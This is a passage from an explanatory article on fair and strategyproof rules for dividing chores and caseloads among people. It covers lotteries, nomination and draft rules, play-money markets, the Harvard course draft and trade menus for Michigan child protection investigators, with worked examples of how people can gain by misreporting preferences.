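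With more chores, the guarantee is 4/3 of the MMS, compared with 1.8 for ten chores without chance. Lin and colleagues prove that no rule that is truthful in expectation can guarantee less than 4/3 for two people. For larger groups, a gap remains between what they can guarantee and what they can rule out:

| People | Block rule | Nomination rule | Proven lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
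| 3 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.14 (8/7) |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.67 | 1.08 (13/12) |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.83 | 1.08 (13/12) |

The limits exist because a fairness guarantee can reward exaggeration. In one of the proofs, four people have the same true costs for 11 chores, adding up to slightly more than 44. If one person slightly exaggerates the cost of four chores, a rule that keeps everyone below 13/12 of their reported MMS must give that person a bundle with a true cost of at most 11. To make honesty just as attractive, the rule would also have to give each honest person an expected cost of at most 11. That is impossible because the four people's costs must add up to more than 44.

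### The 1.97 guarantee for large groups

The nomination rule's guarantee approaches 2 as the group grows, so Lin and colleagues designed another rule for large groups. It handles people who find a few chores terrible and many others mild.

In a group of 100, suppose one chore costs Ana 100 and each of 9,900 others costs her 1. Her MMS is 100, but the block rule could give her the terrible chore plus 99 mild ones, for a total of 199. The new rule gives her one of two roles with equal chance:

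- In the first role, she has a 2% chance of each of her 25 worst chores and a 0.5% chance of each other chore. She might get the terrible chore, but she gets far fewer mild ones. Her burden is at most about 152.
- In the second role, she can't get any of her 25 worst chores, but she has a 1.5% chance of each of the others. Her burden is at most about 149.

Averaged over the two roles, Ana's chance of getting each chore is exactly 1%, so lying doesn't change her expected burden. When someone else has the same kind of preferences, the software pairs that person with Ana and gives them opposite roles. If no one else does, each of her colleagues absorbs a small part of the difference, which works in groups of at least 19.

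Lin and colleagues say a more complicated version lowers the guarantee from 1.97 to 1.875 times the MMS. But for fewer than 66 people, the nomination rule's guarantee is already better than 1.97, so an ordinary workplace team has little use for the new rule.

The block rule and the 1.97 rule give everyone an equal chance of every chore, so their expected total is no lower than that of a lottery that ignores preferences. This means that neither rule will, on average, give people work they mind less. They use preferences only to make the results of the draw fairer.

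Giving everyone an equal chance of getting each chore also limits fairness. Suppose three chores cost Ana 50, 25 and 25, and cost Ben 25, 50 and 25. Each has an MMS of 50. With equal chances, Ana gets the first chore half the time, and whenever she does, one of them has a burden of at least 75, or 1.5 times their MMS. With nominations, Ana does the second chore, Ben does the first, and a coin toss decides the third, so nobody's burden exceeds 50. Lin and colleagues prove that no rule with equal chances can guarantee less than 1.5 times the MMS in a group of any size.

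### When each chore has only two possible costs

Much stronger guarantees are possible if people's preferences are simple enough. Sun and Chen assume that each chore costs a person either nothing or a fixed amount that everyone knows. A weekend shift might count as eight hours of lost free time for anyone with plans and as nothing for anyone without. Their rule has two parts:

1. If anyone says they don't mind a chore, the software gives it to one of those people at random.
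2. If everyone minds it, it joins a list in order of size, which the software hands out by rotation, starting from a random order.

The result has the lowest possible total burden. It is envy-free before the draw and EF1 after it. Nobody can reduce their expected burden by lying, and no group can lie in a way that helps one member on average without hurting another.

Chance makes this possible even in the four-chore example, where every rule without chance failed. If Ana minds only C and D and says so, she does A, B and either C or D, for a burden of 1. If she claims to mind all four, she gets each chore with a probability of one half. Her expected burden from C and D is then also 1, so she gains nothing by lying.

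The guarantee depends on people finding some chores no burden. Suppose a shift would be a burden of 5 to Ana and 50 to each of four colleagues. She is certain to get it if she says she doesn't mind it, but if she claims to mind it as much as they do, her chance of getting it falls to one in five and her expected burden to 1. Also, once a chore can have two different burdens above zero, no rule can always meet all three of Sun and Chen's standards (EF1, evenness in burdens and Pareto efficiency), even if everyone is honest.

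Li and colleagues handle a different case, in which each person finds every chore either heavy or light, and the two weights are the same for everyone. Their rule calculates shares as if everyone worked at the same speed and did the chores they find light first. It then turns those shares into a lottery in which the number of chores any two people get differs by at most one.

The rule is truthful in expectation, Pareto efficient and envy-free before the draw, and envy-free up to one task (EF1) after it. According to Ma and colleagues, this also keeps everyone within 2 − 1/*n* times their maximin share (MMS). The rule comes close to the combination of honesty, efficiency and balance that Highsmith proved impossible when tasks arrive one at a time and preferences vary more widely.

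Suppose Ana finds two night shifts heavy and two early shifts light, while Ben feels the opposite. The rule gives Ana the early shifts and Ben the nights. Ana can't get out of work by calling all four shifts heavy, because everyone's expected number of shifts is the same whatever they say. For the same reason, the rule doesn't always minimise the total burden. If Ana finds every shift heavy and Ben finds every shift light, they still do two each, although the total burden would be lower if Ben did all four.

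A form with only two boxes doesn't make people's preferences that simple. Ana's three original chores cost her 50, 30 and 20, so she would have to decide whether the cleaning counts as heavy or light. The proof doesn't cover someone whose true costs fit neither answer.

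## Accepting some manipulation for a better assignment

Few teams have preferences simple enough for a form with two boxes. When preferences are more varied, strategyproof rules make limited use of what people report. A rule that people can game may use preferences so much better that the team gets a better assignment even after some members lie. With Ana and Ben's three chores, the total burden was 95 after Ana's lie and 100 under a lottery that ignored both their preferences.

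### Why efficiency and balance reward lying

A cleverer rule can't avoid this trade-off, because no rule can be efficient, balanced in the long run and strategyproof all at once (Highsmith's theorem). The proof needs only two workers and two kinds of task, X and Y, which arrive equally often and count equally towards workload. Both workers value a Y at 1, but the first values an X at 3 and the second values it at 2.

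1. Suppose the second worker has at least two Xs and the first has at least five Ys. If they traded two Xs for five Ys, the first worker would gain 6 and give up 5, and the second would gain 5 and give up 4. An efficient rule can't leave that trade undone, so either the second worker has at most one X or the first has at most four Ys.
2. Balance gives each worker about half of all tasks, and about half of all tasks are Xs. In the long run, the first worker therefore gets nearly all the Xs and the second gets nearly all the Ys, which are worth 1 each.
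3. Now the second worker claims to value an X at 4. By the same reasoning, nearly all the Xs go to the second worker, who truly values them at 2 each. The lie has doubled what the second worker gets.

Without balance, the rule could compensate the second worker for getting the less attractive tasks by assigning that worker more of them. Balance leaves only the choice of who gets which kind, which depends entirely on what the two workers say.

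Highsmith's tasks have positive values, but the argument also works for burdens if the rule must assign every task. Suppose on-call shifts and meeting minutes come up equally often. Ana minds a shift 2.5 times as much as the minutes, and Ben minds it 1.6 times as much, so an efficient and balanced rule gives Ben nearly all the shifts. If he claims to mind a shift three times as much as the minutes, Ana gets the shifts. His average burden per task falls from 40 points to 25, and hers rises from 20 to 50.

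Any two of the three properties are possible together. Picking one person to do everything is efficient and strategyproof. Weighted rotation is balanced and strategyproof. Highsmith's Dynamic Pseudomarket Mechanism is efficient and balanced in the long run.

An allocation rule can't guarantee both that caseloads stay balanced at every moment and that no two people would rather swap cases. Suppose two caseworkers will get one case each. One much prefers babies, the other much prefers teenagers, and both feel lukewarm about school-age children. If the first case is a school-age child and goes to the caseworker who prefers babies, the next case might be a baby. The colleague must then take the baby to keep the caseloads balanced, and both would rather swap. The same problem arises if the school-age child goes to the other caseworker and the next case is a teenager.

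### Buying tasks with play money

In the pseudomarket, workers buy chances of getting future tasks. They don't do any trading themselves. They report their preferences once, and the software works out what each of them would buy:

1. Each worker reports how much they value each kind of task.
2. The software gives each worker a budget of play money and sets a price for each kind of future task. Workers buy shares, so someone with a 30% share of a kind of task has a 30% chance of getting each one that arrives.
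3. The software finds the best set of shares that each worker can afford, according to their report.
4. If workers want more than 100% of some kind of task between them, its price goes up. If they want less, it goes down.
5. If a worker's shares add up to more than an equal part of the expected workload, the software cuts that worker's budget. If they add up to less, it raises the budget.
6. Once every share has a buyer and everyone's expected workload is equal, the software stops adjusting. It then assigns each task as it arrives, by a lottery with those shares as the chances.

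Highsmith proves that suitable prices and budgets always exist. The proof doesn't show that repeated adjustment will reach them, but Highsmith's algorithm found them within a fraction of a second in nearly every simulation.

For example, three caseworkers expect cases for six babies and six teenagers. Each values a teenager's case at 1, but they value a baby's case differently. A baby's case costs 2 coins and a teenager's costs 1.

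| | Value of a baby's case | Expected cases with 6 coins each | Adjusted budget | Expected cases after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 3 | 3 babies | 8 | 4 babies |
| Sam | 2 | 3 babies | 6 | 2 babies, 2 teenagers |
| Tess | 1 | 6 teenagers | 4 | 4 teenagers |

With equal budgets, Tess buys only the cheaper cases and gets twice as many as the others. The software moves 2 coins from her to Rosa, and then everyone expects four cases.

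The adjustment can make people envy their colleagues and give them a reason to misreport their preferences. With equal budgets, nobody envies anybody, because everyone could have afforded what their colleagues bought. After the adjustment, Sam values Rosa's four baby cases at 8 and his own cases at 6. If he claims to value a baby's case at 4, the software gives him the four babies and gives Rosa two cases of each kind. The true value of his cases to him then rises from 6 to 8, while the value of Rosa's cases to her falls from 12 to 8.

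Sam doesn't even need to know Rosa's number. When there are only two kinds of case, he could claim a baby's case is worth 1,000 to him and lose nothing.

### Efficiency now, balance later

If everyone is honest, the pseudomarket is Pareto efficient both before and after the tasks arrive. If two workers wanted to swap tasks afterwards, they could have gained by trading small shares of those tasks beforehand, and the market would already have made that trade.

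A designer could use the same method for chores by defining a chore's value as some large number minus its burden. As long as everyone does the same number of chores, the large number adds the same amount to each person's total, so it doesn't affect which assignment anyone prefers. But the efficiency guarantee becomes weaker, because it rules out only missed trades in which everyone keeps the same number of chores, such as a night shift for an early shift, and not trades such as one night shift for two rounds of minute-taking.

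The workloads are equal only on average, because the software assigns each task by a separate random draw. Highsmith proves that the expected deviation from an equal workload, averaged over workers, is at most the square root of the number of tasks per worker. The median US caseworker handles 55 cases a year, or 13.75 a quarter, so the limit is about 3.7 cases (27% of the caseload) over a quarter and about 7.4 cases (13%) over a year.

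The square root arises because each case is drawn separately. The variance of a caseworker's number of cases is at most the average, and the expected deviation is at most the square root of the variance. A lottery with equal chances has the same limit, while rotation keeps everyone within one case of each other. At the limit, it would be normal for one caseworker to get 10 cases in a quarter while a colleague got 17, and they would notice because they can see each other's caseloads.

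People may also prefer work they do badly, perhaps because it takes less effort. Before changing anything, an agency can check for this by asking caseworkers which kinds of case they prefer, then using its records from rotation to see whether they do better with those cases. In Highsmith's simulations with around 20 workers, an estimate based on this comparison correctly predicted whether the pseudomarket would raise or lower productivity about 90% of the time.

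### When lying stops paying

Sam's lie works so well because there are only three workers and two kinds of case. Highsmith proves that as the numbers of workers and kinds of task grow together, the chance that a worker could gain more than any fixed amount by lying goes to zero. This requires that the number of kinds grows no faster than the number of workers, that no kind dominates the arrivals, and that every task counts equally towards workload.

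In a large and varied market, an honest worker already gets almost only their favourite kinds of task, so they can't improve their assignment much by lying. Sam was stuck with teenagers because Rosa also wanted babies. If the office distinguished cases by age, language, neighbourhood and medical needs, he would probably find some that he liked very much and few colleagues wanted.

To see how large a market has to be, Highsmith simulated 100 markets at each of a range of sizes and measured how far an honest worker was from their best possible balanced assignment, as a percentage of the distance between their best and worst balanced assignments. No lie can gain more than that, and the best lie may gain much less. Sam's lie gained 50%, because his honest value of 6 was halfway between his worst possible value of 4 and his best of 8.

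| Simulated market | Most a lie could gain, on average |
|---|---|
| 4 workers, 2 kinds of task, equal weights | about 21% |
| 24 workers, up to 24 kinds, equal weights | about 7% |
| 60 workers, about 8 kinds, equal weights | about 5% |
| Random unequal weights | possibly over 50%, with no decline as the market grew |

With unequal weights, nearly every worker in a large market could gain more than 10% by lying. A worker could lie to get more tasks that each count for little. With chores, someone would instead try to collect tasks that count for many hours but don't bother them much. An employer who counts an on-call shift as eight hours and taking the minutes as three therefore can't rely on the theorem. They could run a separate market for each group of tasks with equal weight, but each market would then have fewer kinds of task.

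The theorem also assumes that people have different tastes. Some kinds of task can be more popular than others, but every kind must have some chance of being among a worker's favourites. A New Year's Eve shift that everyone dreads doesn't meet this condition.

When everyone was honest, the pseudomarket generally improved on rotation by at least 25% of the same distance. For an agency with 24 caseworkers and equal weights, this is much more than the 7% that a caseworker could gain by lying. Highsmith estimates that several hundred US counties have enough cases to employ at least 18 caseworkers. Four engineers who share weekday and weekend on-call shifts are in much the same position as Sam, and their manager should expect them to exaggerate.

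### The course draft at Harvard Business School

Simulations can't show how much people will lie in practice, or how much damage their lies will do. *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2012) studied a real group with a lot at stake, although its members were competing for something they wanted. Since the mid-1990s, Harvard Business School had used a draft to divide about 9,000 elective course places a year among about 900 second-year students. Each student ranked the courses, and a computer picked for them, one course per round. The first round went in random order, and each later round reversed the order of the one before, until everyone had ten courses.

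Students can easily profit from lying in this draft. Suppose three students take two courses each, and courses A, B, C and D have two places each. Sofia likes B best, then A, C and D. The others both like A best, but one likes B second and the other likes it least. If everyone is honest, Sofia picks B first, A is full by the second round, and she ends up with B and C. If she ranks A first instead, she has a two-in-three chance of getting it, and she can then take B in the second round. If she comes last in the first round, she still gets B and C, so lying can't leave her worse off.

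In a 2010 working paper of the same title, Budish and Cantillon prove a general version of this for large classes. A student never does worse by taking their ten favourite courses and moving those that will fill up ahead of those that won't. The school made this easy by holding a trial run in May and telling students which courses had been oversubscribed.

It also asked students in early May 2005, before the trial run, to name their five favourite courses. Budish and Cantillon treat these answers as true preferences and compare them with the same students' rankings in the real July draft. According to the working paper, July demand was significantly higher than May demand for seven of the 12 most oversubscribed courses, and significantly lower for none. Of the 47 courses that hadn't filled up in the trial run, 26 had lower demand in July and none had higher.

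In a poll the following January, students' preferences had mostly returned to the May pattern, which suggests that they had not simply learned between May and July which courses were good. Demand differed significantly from May for only 16% of courses, compared with 49% in July. Only 163 students answered the January poll, so it would have missed some real differences. But unlike the July changes, the changes it did find were not systematically related to how popular a course was.

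### What the lies cost, and why honesty cost more

*Web Appendix for "The Multi-unit Assignment Problem"* (Budish and Cantillon, 2011) gives results for three cases: the draft if everyone had been honest, the draft as students actually played it, and a serial dictatorship with a random order. The second column shows the average rank of the courses students got, according to their true preferences. The best possible average is 5.5.

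| | Average rank of courses | Got their favourite course | Got all ten favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, everyone honest | 7.66 | 82.2% | 1.5% |
| Draft, as played | 7.99 | 63.3% | 2.2% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 8.74 | 49.0% | 29.7% |

Almost one student in five lost their favourite course because of lying. A student can't exaggerate a preference for a course they already rank first, but can lose it to someone who exaggerates. In the working paper, Budish and Cantillon find that lying left 45% of students clearly worse off and 5% clearly better off. They also find that students could have made beneficial swaps involving about 15% of the places, or 6% under the strictest test.

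But switching to a serial dictatorship, which is strategyproof, would have been worse. Another 14% of students would have lost their favourite course, and the average rank would have worsened by more than twice as much as it did because of lying.

The school never used a serial dictatorship, so the results for that method come from a simulation that assumes students report honestly. The researchers also had to reconstruct students' true preferences below their top five from the July rankings, which understates how much they lied. The three results stayed in the same order under every alternative the researchers tried. When they treated every puzzling July ranking as a strategic mistake, the average rank was 8.25 for the draft as played and 9.95 for the serial dictatorship.

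Budish and Cantillon call the problem with serial dictatorship "callousness". A student who chooses early takes their tenth course even if they barely prefer it to the eleventh and it is a later student's favourite. The later student loses much more than the early one gains, so the average result is worse even for students who don't mind taking risks.

### From courses to chores

The same reasoning applies to chores when everyone does a fixed number and the group has to do them all. Picking favourite courses and picking the mildest chores are then the same problem. Budish and Cantillon give an example with two people and four items, in which each person is equally likely to have any ranking. For chores, it works out like this:

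| Order of picks | Average rank (1 is mildest) | Chance of getting your mildest chore | Chance of getting your worst chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ana, Ben, Ben | 2.00 | 75% | 25% |
| Ana, Ben, Ben, Ana | 1.94 | 87.5% | 17% |

These are averages for the two of them. Under the first order, Ben also has a one-in-six chance of getting both of his worst chores, which can't happen to anyone under the second.

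A draft gives more people their favourite item than a serial dictatorship does, and the gap grows with group size. If everyone takes ten items and rankings are random, about 95% of people in a large group get their favourite in a draft where everyone picks honestly, compared with about half under a serial dictatorship.

If Ana and Ben rank the chores identically, the average rank is the same under both orders. The draft still spreads the bad chores more evenly, because Ana gets the mildest and the worst while Ben gets the two in between. Budish and Cantillon prove that students have no reason to lie in the draft if all students have the same preferences and everyone else is honest. Lying can help when people partly agree, as Sofia and her classmates did about course A.

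The Harvard percentages don't apply to a hospital ward. The school offered about 10,900 places in July and filled about 9,300, so students could leave many of the least popular places empty, whereas a ward has to fill every night shift. Nurses who work together for years can also predict each other's choices better than students who go through the draft once, so they may lie more successfully.

A designer can reduce the damage by having a computer game the system for everyone. Budish and Cantillon's *proxy draft* asks students for their true preferences, draws the random order, and predicts when each course will fill up. The computer then uses those predictions to submit the best possible ranking for each student. A student who lied would only get a ranking designed to win the wrong courses. In simulations reported in the web appendix, the results were better than those of the draft as played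 but worse than those of an honest draft. Assuming that students care about average rank and don't mind risk, 60% would prefer the proxy draft and 39% the draft as played.

The proof that honesty is best in the proxy draft assumes a class so large that one student's ranking doesn't affect when courses fill up. In a team of five, one person's report can easily change which chores are left.

Group size may also determine whether a draft or a play-money market is harder to game. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) tests a course market in which students have nearly equal budgets. In its experiments, the Harvard draft was always easier to manipulate than the market. But it cites another study, based on 17 students who ranked each other, in which a version of the market was significantly easier to manipulate than a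 version of the draft. The studies also used different algorithms, so group size may not fully explain the difference.

### Putting a number on the temptation

Researchers often measure how much a rule rewards lying by its *incentive ratio*. For goods, this is the most someone can get by lying, divided by what they would get by being honest, in the worst case over everyone's preferences. *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2020) assumes the liar knows what everyone else will report. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1, and a ratio of 2 means that lying can at most double what someone gets.

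For chores, the natural equivalent is a person's burden when honest divided by the lowest burden they could get by lying. The table combines published values for goods with one derived from Ana and Ben's four chores.

| Rule | What it divides | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategyproof rule | Goods or chores | 1 |
| Taking turns, one item at a time | Indivisible goods | 2 |
| Taking turns, one item at a time | Indivisible chores | No limit |
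| Probabilistic serial | Divisible goods | 2 |
| Maximum Nash welfare | Divisible goods | 2 |

In *probabilistic serial*, everyone collects shares of their favourite remaining item at the same speed until it runs out, then moves on to their next favourite. *Maximum Nash welfare* chooses the division with the highest product of everyone's values. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) cites earlier work showing that three rules, including these two, have an incentive ratio of 2, meaning that no one can more than double the value they receive by misreporting their preferences. Some rules for two people have lower ratios. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) gives an envy-free rule for dividing one good between two people with a ratio of 4/3, while maximum Nash welfare has a ratio of at least 3/2.

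When people take turns choosing chores, there is no limit to how much one of them can gain by lying, because an honest person can get stuck with a terrible chore that they could have avoided. When Ana and Ben took turns choosing among emails, filing, stocktaking and phones, Ben ended up with phones and stocktaking if he chose honestly, but phones and filing if he picked filing first. Suppose phones are a burden of 1 to him, filing 2, emails 3 and stocktaking 300. Lying cuts his burden from 301 to 3, a ratio of about 100, and the ratio grows without limit as stocktaking gets worse.

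The housework app Kajibuntan has a ratio of at least 1.67, because Mika's lie cut her burden from 100 to 60. A search might well find a lie that cuts the liar's burden by a larger factor.

The incentive ratio also depends on whether the designer scores cases by value or by burden. Sam's lie raised the value of his cases from 6 to 8, a ratio of 1.33. If the office instead recorded a burden of 1 for each baby's case and 2 for each teenager's, Sam's preferences would be the same, but his lie would lower his burden from 6 to 4, a ratio of 1.5. Highsmith's measure gives 50% both ways, so it is more useful for comparing rules that assign everyone the same number of tasks.

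According to *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division*, even a ratio of 2 keeps the incentive to lie reasonably small. That seems optimistic, since many people would tell a small lie to halve their night shifts. The ratio also doesn't measure how the lie affects everyone else, such as the 35 points Ben lost because Ana lied about the original three chores.

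## Offering trades from a guaranteed default

Sam could gain by lying in Highsmith's pseudomarket because his claims affected the prices and budgets. A designer can prevent this by fixing the exchange rates before anyone states a preference and by letting everyone keep what rotation would have given them.

For example, the software could offer to swap one of Ana's on-call shifts for two of Ben's rounds of minutes, the trade that rotation left undone, and make the swap only if both accept. Anyone who answered falsely could then only block a trade they want or end up with one they don't.

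In *Reforming Rotations*, Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for child protection investigators in Michigan, who look into reports of abuse and neglect and recommend whether a child should go into foster care. Their offices assign most cases by rotation. The design divides cases into high-risk and low-risk and is meant to reduce wrong decisions about children. It uses investigators' preferences only to ensure that nobody gets a caseload they find heavier than their share under rotation.

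### Three options and two rates

Suppose rotation would give each investigator 10 low-risk and 4 high-risk cases. An investigator may keep this default, drop 1.5 low-risk cases for each extra high-risk case she takes, or take 2.5 more low-risk cases for each high-risk case she gives up.

The best choice depends on how many low-risk cases feel as burdensome to her as one high-risk case. The table gives the total burden, counted in low-risk cases, for three investigators:

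| Choice | High-risk | Low-risk | Ivy (1 high = 1.2 low) | Noor (1 high = 2 low) | Paul (1 high = 2.7 low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take two high-risk cases | 6 | 7 | **14.2** | 19 | 23.2 |
| Keep the default | 4 | 10 | 14.8 | **18** | 20.8 |
| Give up two high-risk cases | 2 | 15 | 17.4 | 19 | **20.4** |

Anyone whose ratio is below 1.5 does best to take high-risk cases, and anyone above 2.5 does best to give them up. Everyone in between should keep the default.

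Suppose the agency used a single rate and wanted Ivy to do more high-risk cases. Raising the rate would make giving them up less attractive, but it would also let her drop more low-risk cases for each high-risk case she takes, so she would do less work overall. With two rates, the agency can require people to take more low-risk cases for each high-risk case they give up, without letting those who take high-risk cases drop more low-risk ones. Baron and colleagues prove that in a very large office, under some conditions on how preferences vary, no more complicated scheme does better than two rates per person. Without those conditions, four rates are enough.

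### Why honesty pays

Ivy's answer determines only the direction in which she trades. If she claimed that a high-risk case was as bad as 1,000 low-risk ones, her rates would stay the same and she would be asking for a trade she doesn't want.

She doesn't need to predict what her colleagues will do, either. The software may carry out only part of a trade, but each part helps her if she chose honestly. At worst, she keeps the default. If she lies and asks to give up high-risk cases, the best possible result is that the trade falls through and she keeps the default. Economists call a rule *obviously strategyproof* when, as here, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of any lie.

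This is also why the rate for taking high-risk cases can't be higher than the rate for giving them up. If the two rates were swapped, Noor would gain from trading in either direction, and the better trade for her would depend on how much of each the software could carry out.

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2026) extends the idea to more than two kinds of task. Suppose a ward offers nurses two trades, nights for weekends and nights for early shifts. A nurse who hates nights may like both, and would then have to guess which is more likely to go through. To avoid such guesses, the options must differ enough that nobody would gain from more than one of them. The menu can then have at most one more option than there are kinds of task. Valenzuela-Stookey proves that, among rules where people choose from a menu of possible trades,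 the only obviously strategyproof ones use menus like this or give people no choice at all.

The guarantee depends on a default that people can't influence. If the software based each person's default on last year's caseload, someone could avoid high-risk cases for a year to get a default with fewer of them. The rates also depend on the agency's beliefs about preferences in general, and it may want to update those beliefs from people's reports. Baron and colleagues suggest using only reports from other offices, so that nobody's answer affects their own future rates.

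If a belief about preferences is wrong, fewer useful trades take place, but the guarantee still holds and nobody gains a reason to lie. If nobody wants any of the trades offered, the office goes back to rotation. Baron and colleagues' April 2024 draft includes a proof that no rule can beat rotation for every possible spread of preferences.

### Every case has to go to someone

If all three investigators had the same menu, no trade could go through. Ivy would drop three low-risk cases and Paul would take on five, but the office doesn't have two extra low-risk cases to give him. The rates therefore have to differ between people. Suppose the agency finds that Paul is relatively good at low-risk cases and lets him give up high-risk cases at a rate of 1.5. He then takes on exactly the three that Ivy drops:

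| | High-risk | Low-risk | Burden under rotation | Burden after trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | 6 | 7 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| Noor | 4 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Paul | 2 | 13 | 20.8 | 18.4 |

If more people want to give up high-risk cases than take them, the software carries out only compatible trades, choosing the ones that most reduce wrong decisions.

To keep people honest, the design gives up an equal split of cases, since Ivy now has 13 and Paul has 15. It also gives up Pareto efficiency. Two colleagues with ratios of 1.6 and 2.4 would both gain by trading at a rate of 2, but both will keep the default if they each have Ivy's menu.

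The example so far assumes that the agency knows in advance how many cases there will be. In reality it has to assign each case within 24 hours, without knowing what will come next. The software therefore treats the numbers in the table as targets, and gives each new case to whoever has received the smallest fraction of their target for that kind of case. If Ivy has had three of her six high-risk cases, Noor two of her four and Paul none of his two, the next high-risk case goes to Paul.

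This makes the guarantee approximate, because the forecast can be wrong. Suppose 18 high-risk cases arrive instead of 12, with low-risk cases as expected. Ivy ends up with about nine high-risk and seven low-risk cases, a burden of 17.8. Rotation would have given her six high-risk and ten low-risk cases, a burden of 17.2. If she had foreseen the surge, she would have done better by claiming to prefer the default, so honesty is also only approximately her best choice. Baron and colleagues prove that running the scheme for long enough makes both errors as small as the designer likes, relative to the total workload.

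### The Michigan simulations

The records cover 322,758 investigations by 908 investigators between 2008 and 2016. Baron and colleagues count the quarter of cases with the highest predicted risk of further maltreatment as high-risk. A *false positive* is a child who goes into foster care but would have been safe at home, and a *false negative* is a child who stays at home and suffers further maltreatment. They use a new investigation within six months as a proxy for maltreatment.

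Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child placed in foster care. Rotation still makes investigators comparable, because it gives everyone in an office a similar mix of cases. Suppose one investigator places 2% of children in foster care and has false negatives in 9% of cases, while a colleague places 3% and has false negatives in 8%. The colleague's extra placements exactly match the extra cases of maltreatment prevented, so both must have the same rate of false positives.

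To measure preferences, the researchers surveyed investigators across the state. On average, respondents considered one high-risk case as burdensome as about 3.6 low-risk ones, though their answers varied widely. Only 322 people answered these questions, roughly a quarter of those who received the survey.

The simulations used half of each investigator's cases to estimate performance and the other half to measure the results. The table compares the design with an equal split of cases:

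| Simulation | False positives | False negatives | Foster care placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −13.9% | −1.5% | −2.6% |
| Five largest counties | −23.1% | −2.3% | −5.4% |
| Whole state, if the agency knew everyone's preferences | −39.2% | −4.3% | −6.6% |

A September 2024 version, *Mechanism Reform* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024), gives smaller reductions of 11%, 1% and 2%. The 2026 paper gets almost the same figures when it assumes that every ratio from 1 to 2 is equally likely instead of using the survey answers.

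In the whole-state simulation, false positives fall by 1,017 and false negatives by 755. Total placements fall by only 262, because investigators also place 755 more children who would have been maltreated at home.

The last row of the table shows that the agency could reduce false positives almost three times as much if it knew people's preferences. Small offices are another big obstacle. If trades had to match only on average, as in a very large office, false positives would fall by 27.7%. Having to assign cases as they arrive makes almost no difference. More detailed menus might not add much either. With preferences known, dividing cases into four risk levels instead of two increases the overall reduction in social cost only from 14% to 16%.

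That measure of social cost counts a false negative as a quarter as bad as a false positive, which is a value judgement. An agency that disagreed might want different rates, although investigators' performance rankings changed little when the researchers halved or doubled this weight.

All these results come from simulations, not a field trial, and they assume that investigators would choose the trades that suit them and handle each kind of case as well as before. A randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo), found fewer later reports of maltreatment when supervisors could see risk scores, but it did not test a way of assigning cases. *Strategic Simplicity in Multidimensional Screening* (Valenzuela-Stookey, Baron and Lombardo, 2026) applies menus of trades to prosecutors' misdemeanour cases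 as well as to child protection.

### What happens when the agency ignores preferences

A much simpler approach for an agency with performance data would be to keep everyone's number of cases the same and send the high-risk ones to whoever is relatively best at them. *Mechanism Reform for Task Allocation* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *nominal* workload, the number of tasks, from *real* workload, how burdensome the tasks are to the person doing them. If Paul swapped three low-risk cases for three high-risk ones, he would still have 14 cases, but his burden would rise from 20.8 to 25.9.

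In the Michigan simulations, this simpler method reduces errors by more than the menu of trades does, but 27% of investigators end up at least 10% worse off. The investigators who lose the most are relatively good at high-risk cases and strongly dislike them. Those in the top quarter on both counts are 60% worse off on average. With the menu, 26% of investigators are at least 10% better off, and nobody loses more than the equivalent of 10 low-risk cases, compared with an average total burden of 562.

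These losses could lead investigators to leave. Rotation gives some investigators riskier caseloads by chance, and Baron and colleagues used this to estimate their effect on turnover. When the average risk of an investigator's caseload was one standard deviation higher, the risk of leaving was 149% higher. The increase was 104% in the April 2024 draft, which covered 783 investigators, so the exact size is uncertain. The simpler method's advantage in accuracy depends on its best investigators staying.

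### Doing the work badly on purpose

Sending hard cases to whoever handles them best also gives people a reason to handle them badly, just as someone might do the data cleaning carelessly to avoid getting it again. In child protection, deliberately handling a case badly is worse than lying about a preference because it harms children as well as a colleague. It is also hard to prove, since a careless decision about foster care can look like an honest mistake.

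The guaranteed default removes much of the temptation. Ivy can refuse extra high-risk cases however good her record is, so for most investigators performance affects only the exchange rates.

To see how, let *r* be the net benefit to the agency of having Ivy handle one more high-risk case, divided by the net benefit of having her handle one more low-risk case. If the agency thinks that every preference ratio from 1 to 2.75 is equally likely, its best rates for her are

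- √*r* for taking high-risk cases, and
- (*r* + 2.75) / 2 for giving them up.

With *r* = 2.25, these rates are the 1.5 and 2.5 from the original menu. If Ivy's work on high-risk cases gets worse and *r* falls to 2, the rates become about 1.41 and 2.38. This hurts Ivy, who wants high-risk cases, because taking two of them now lets her drop only 2.8 low-risk cases instead of 3. Baron and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on preferences, an investigator who chose honestly can't gain by doing slightly worse at the kind of case she specialises in.

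But the change from 2.5 to 2.38 helps anyone who wants to give up high-risk cases, so they can gain by doing *those* cases badly. This hardly matters in a very large office, because people who give up high-risk cases normally give up all of them and have none left to do badly. In a small office, though, Paul still has two, and everyone had four under the old rotation, when the agency was collecting its performance data.

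The proof also covers only small changes in performance. Someone whose work is bad enough on both kinds of case may get no cases at all, and the formal rule has no penalty for this, so the employer still needs ordinary supervision and discipline. The proof doesn't rule out a two-step lie either, in which someone asks for cases they dislike, handles them badly and gets better terms the next time, though they would first have to work through a caseload they didn't want.

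An agency can partly protect itself by setting the rates from records that predate the scheme's announcement. But those records go out of date, and new investigators have none. Baron and colleagues would keep newcomers on the default until the agency can estimate their performance. That gives newcomers who dislike high-risk cases some time to make themselves look bad at them.

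## Paying people or giving them points

The trades designed for Michigan would reward an investigator for taking a hard case by removing some easy ones. An employer who can pay money has a simpler option that gives every chore to the person who minds it least, and neither Ana nor Ben can gain by lying.

### Paid what the other person asked

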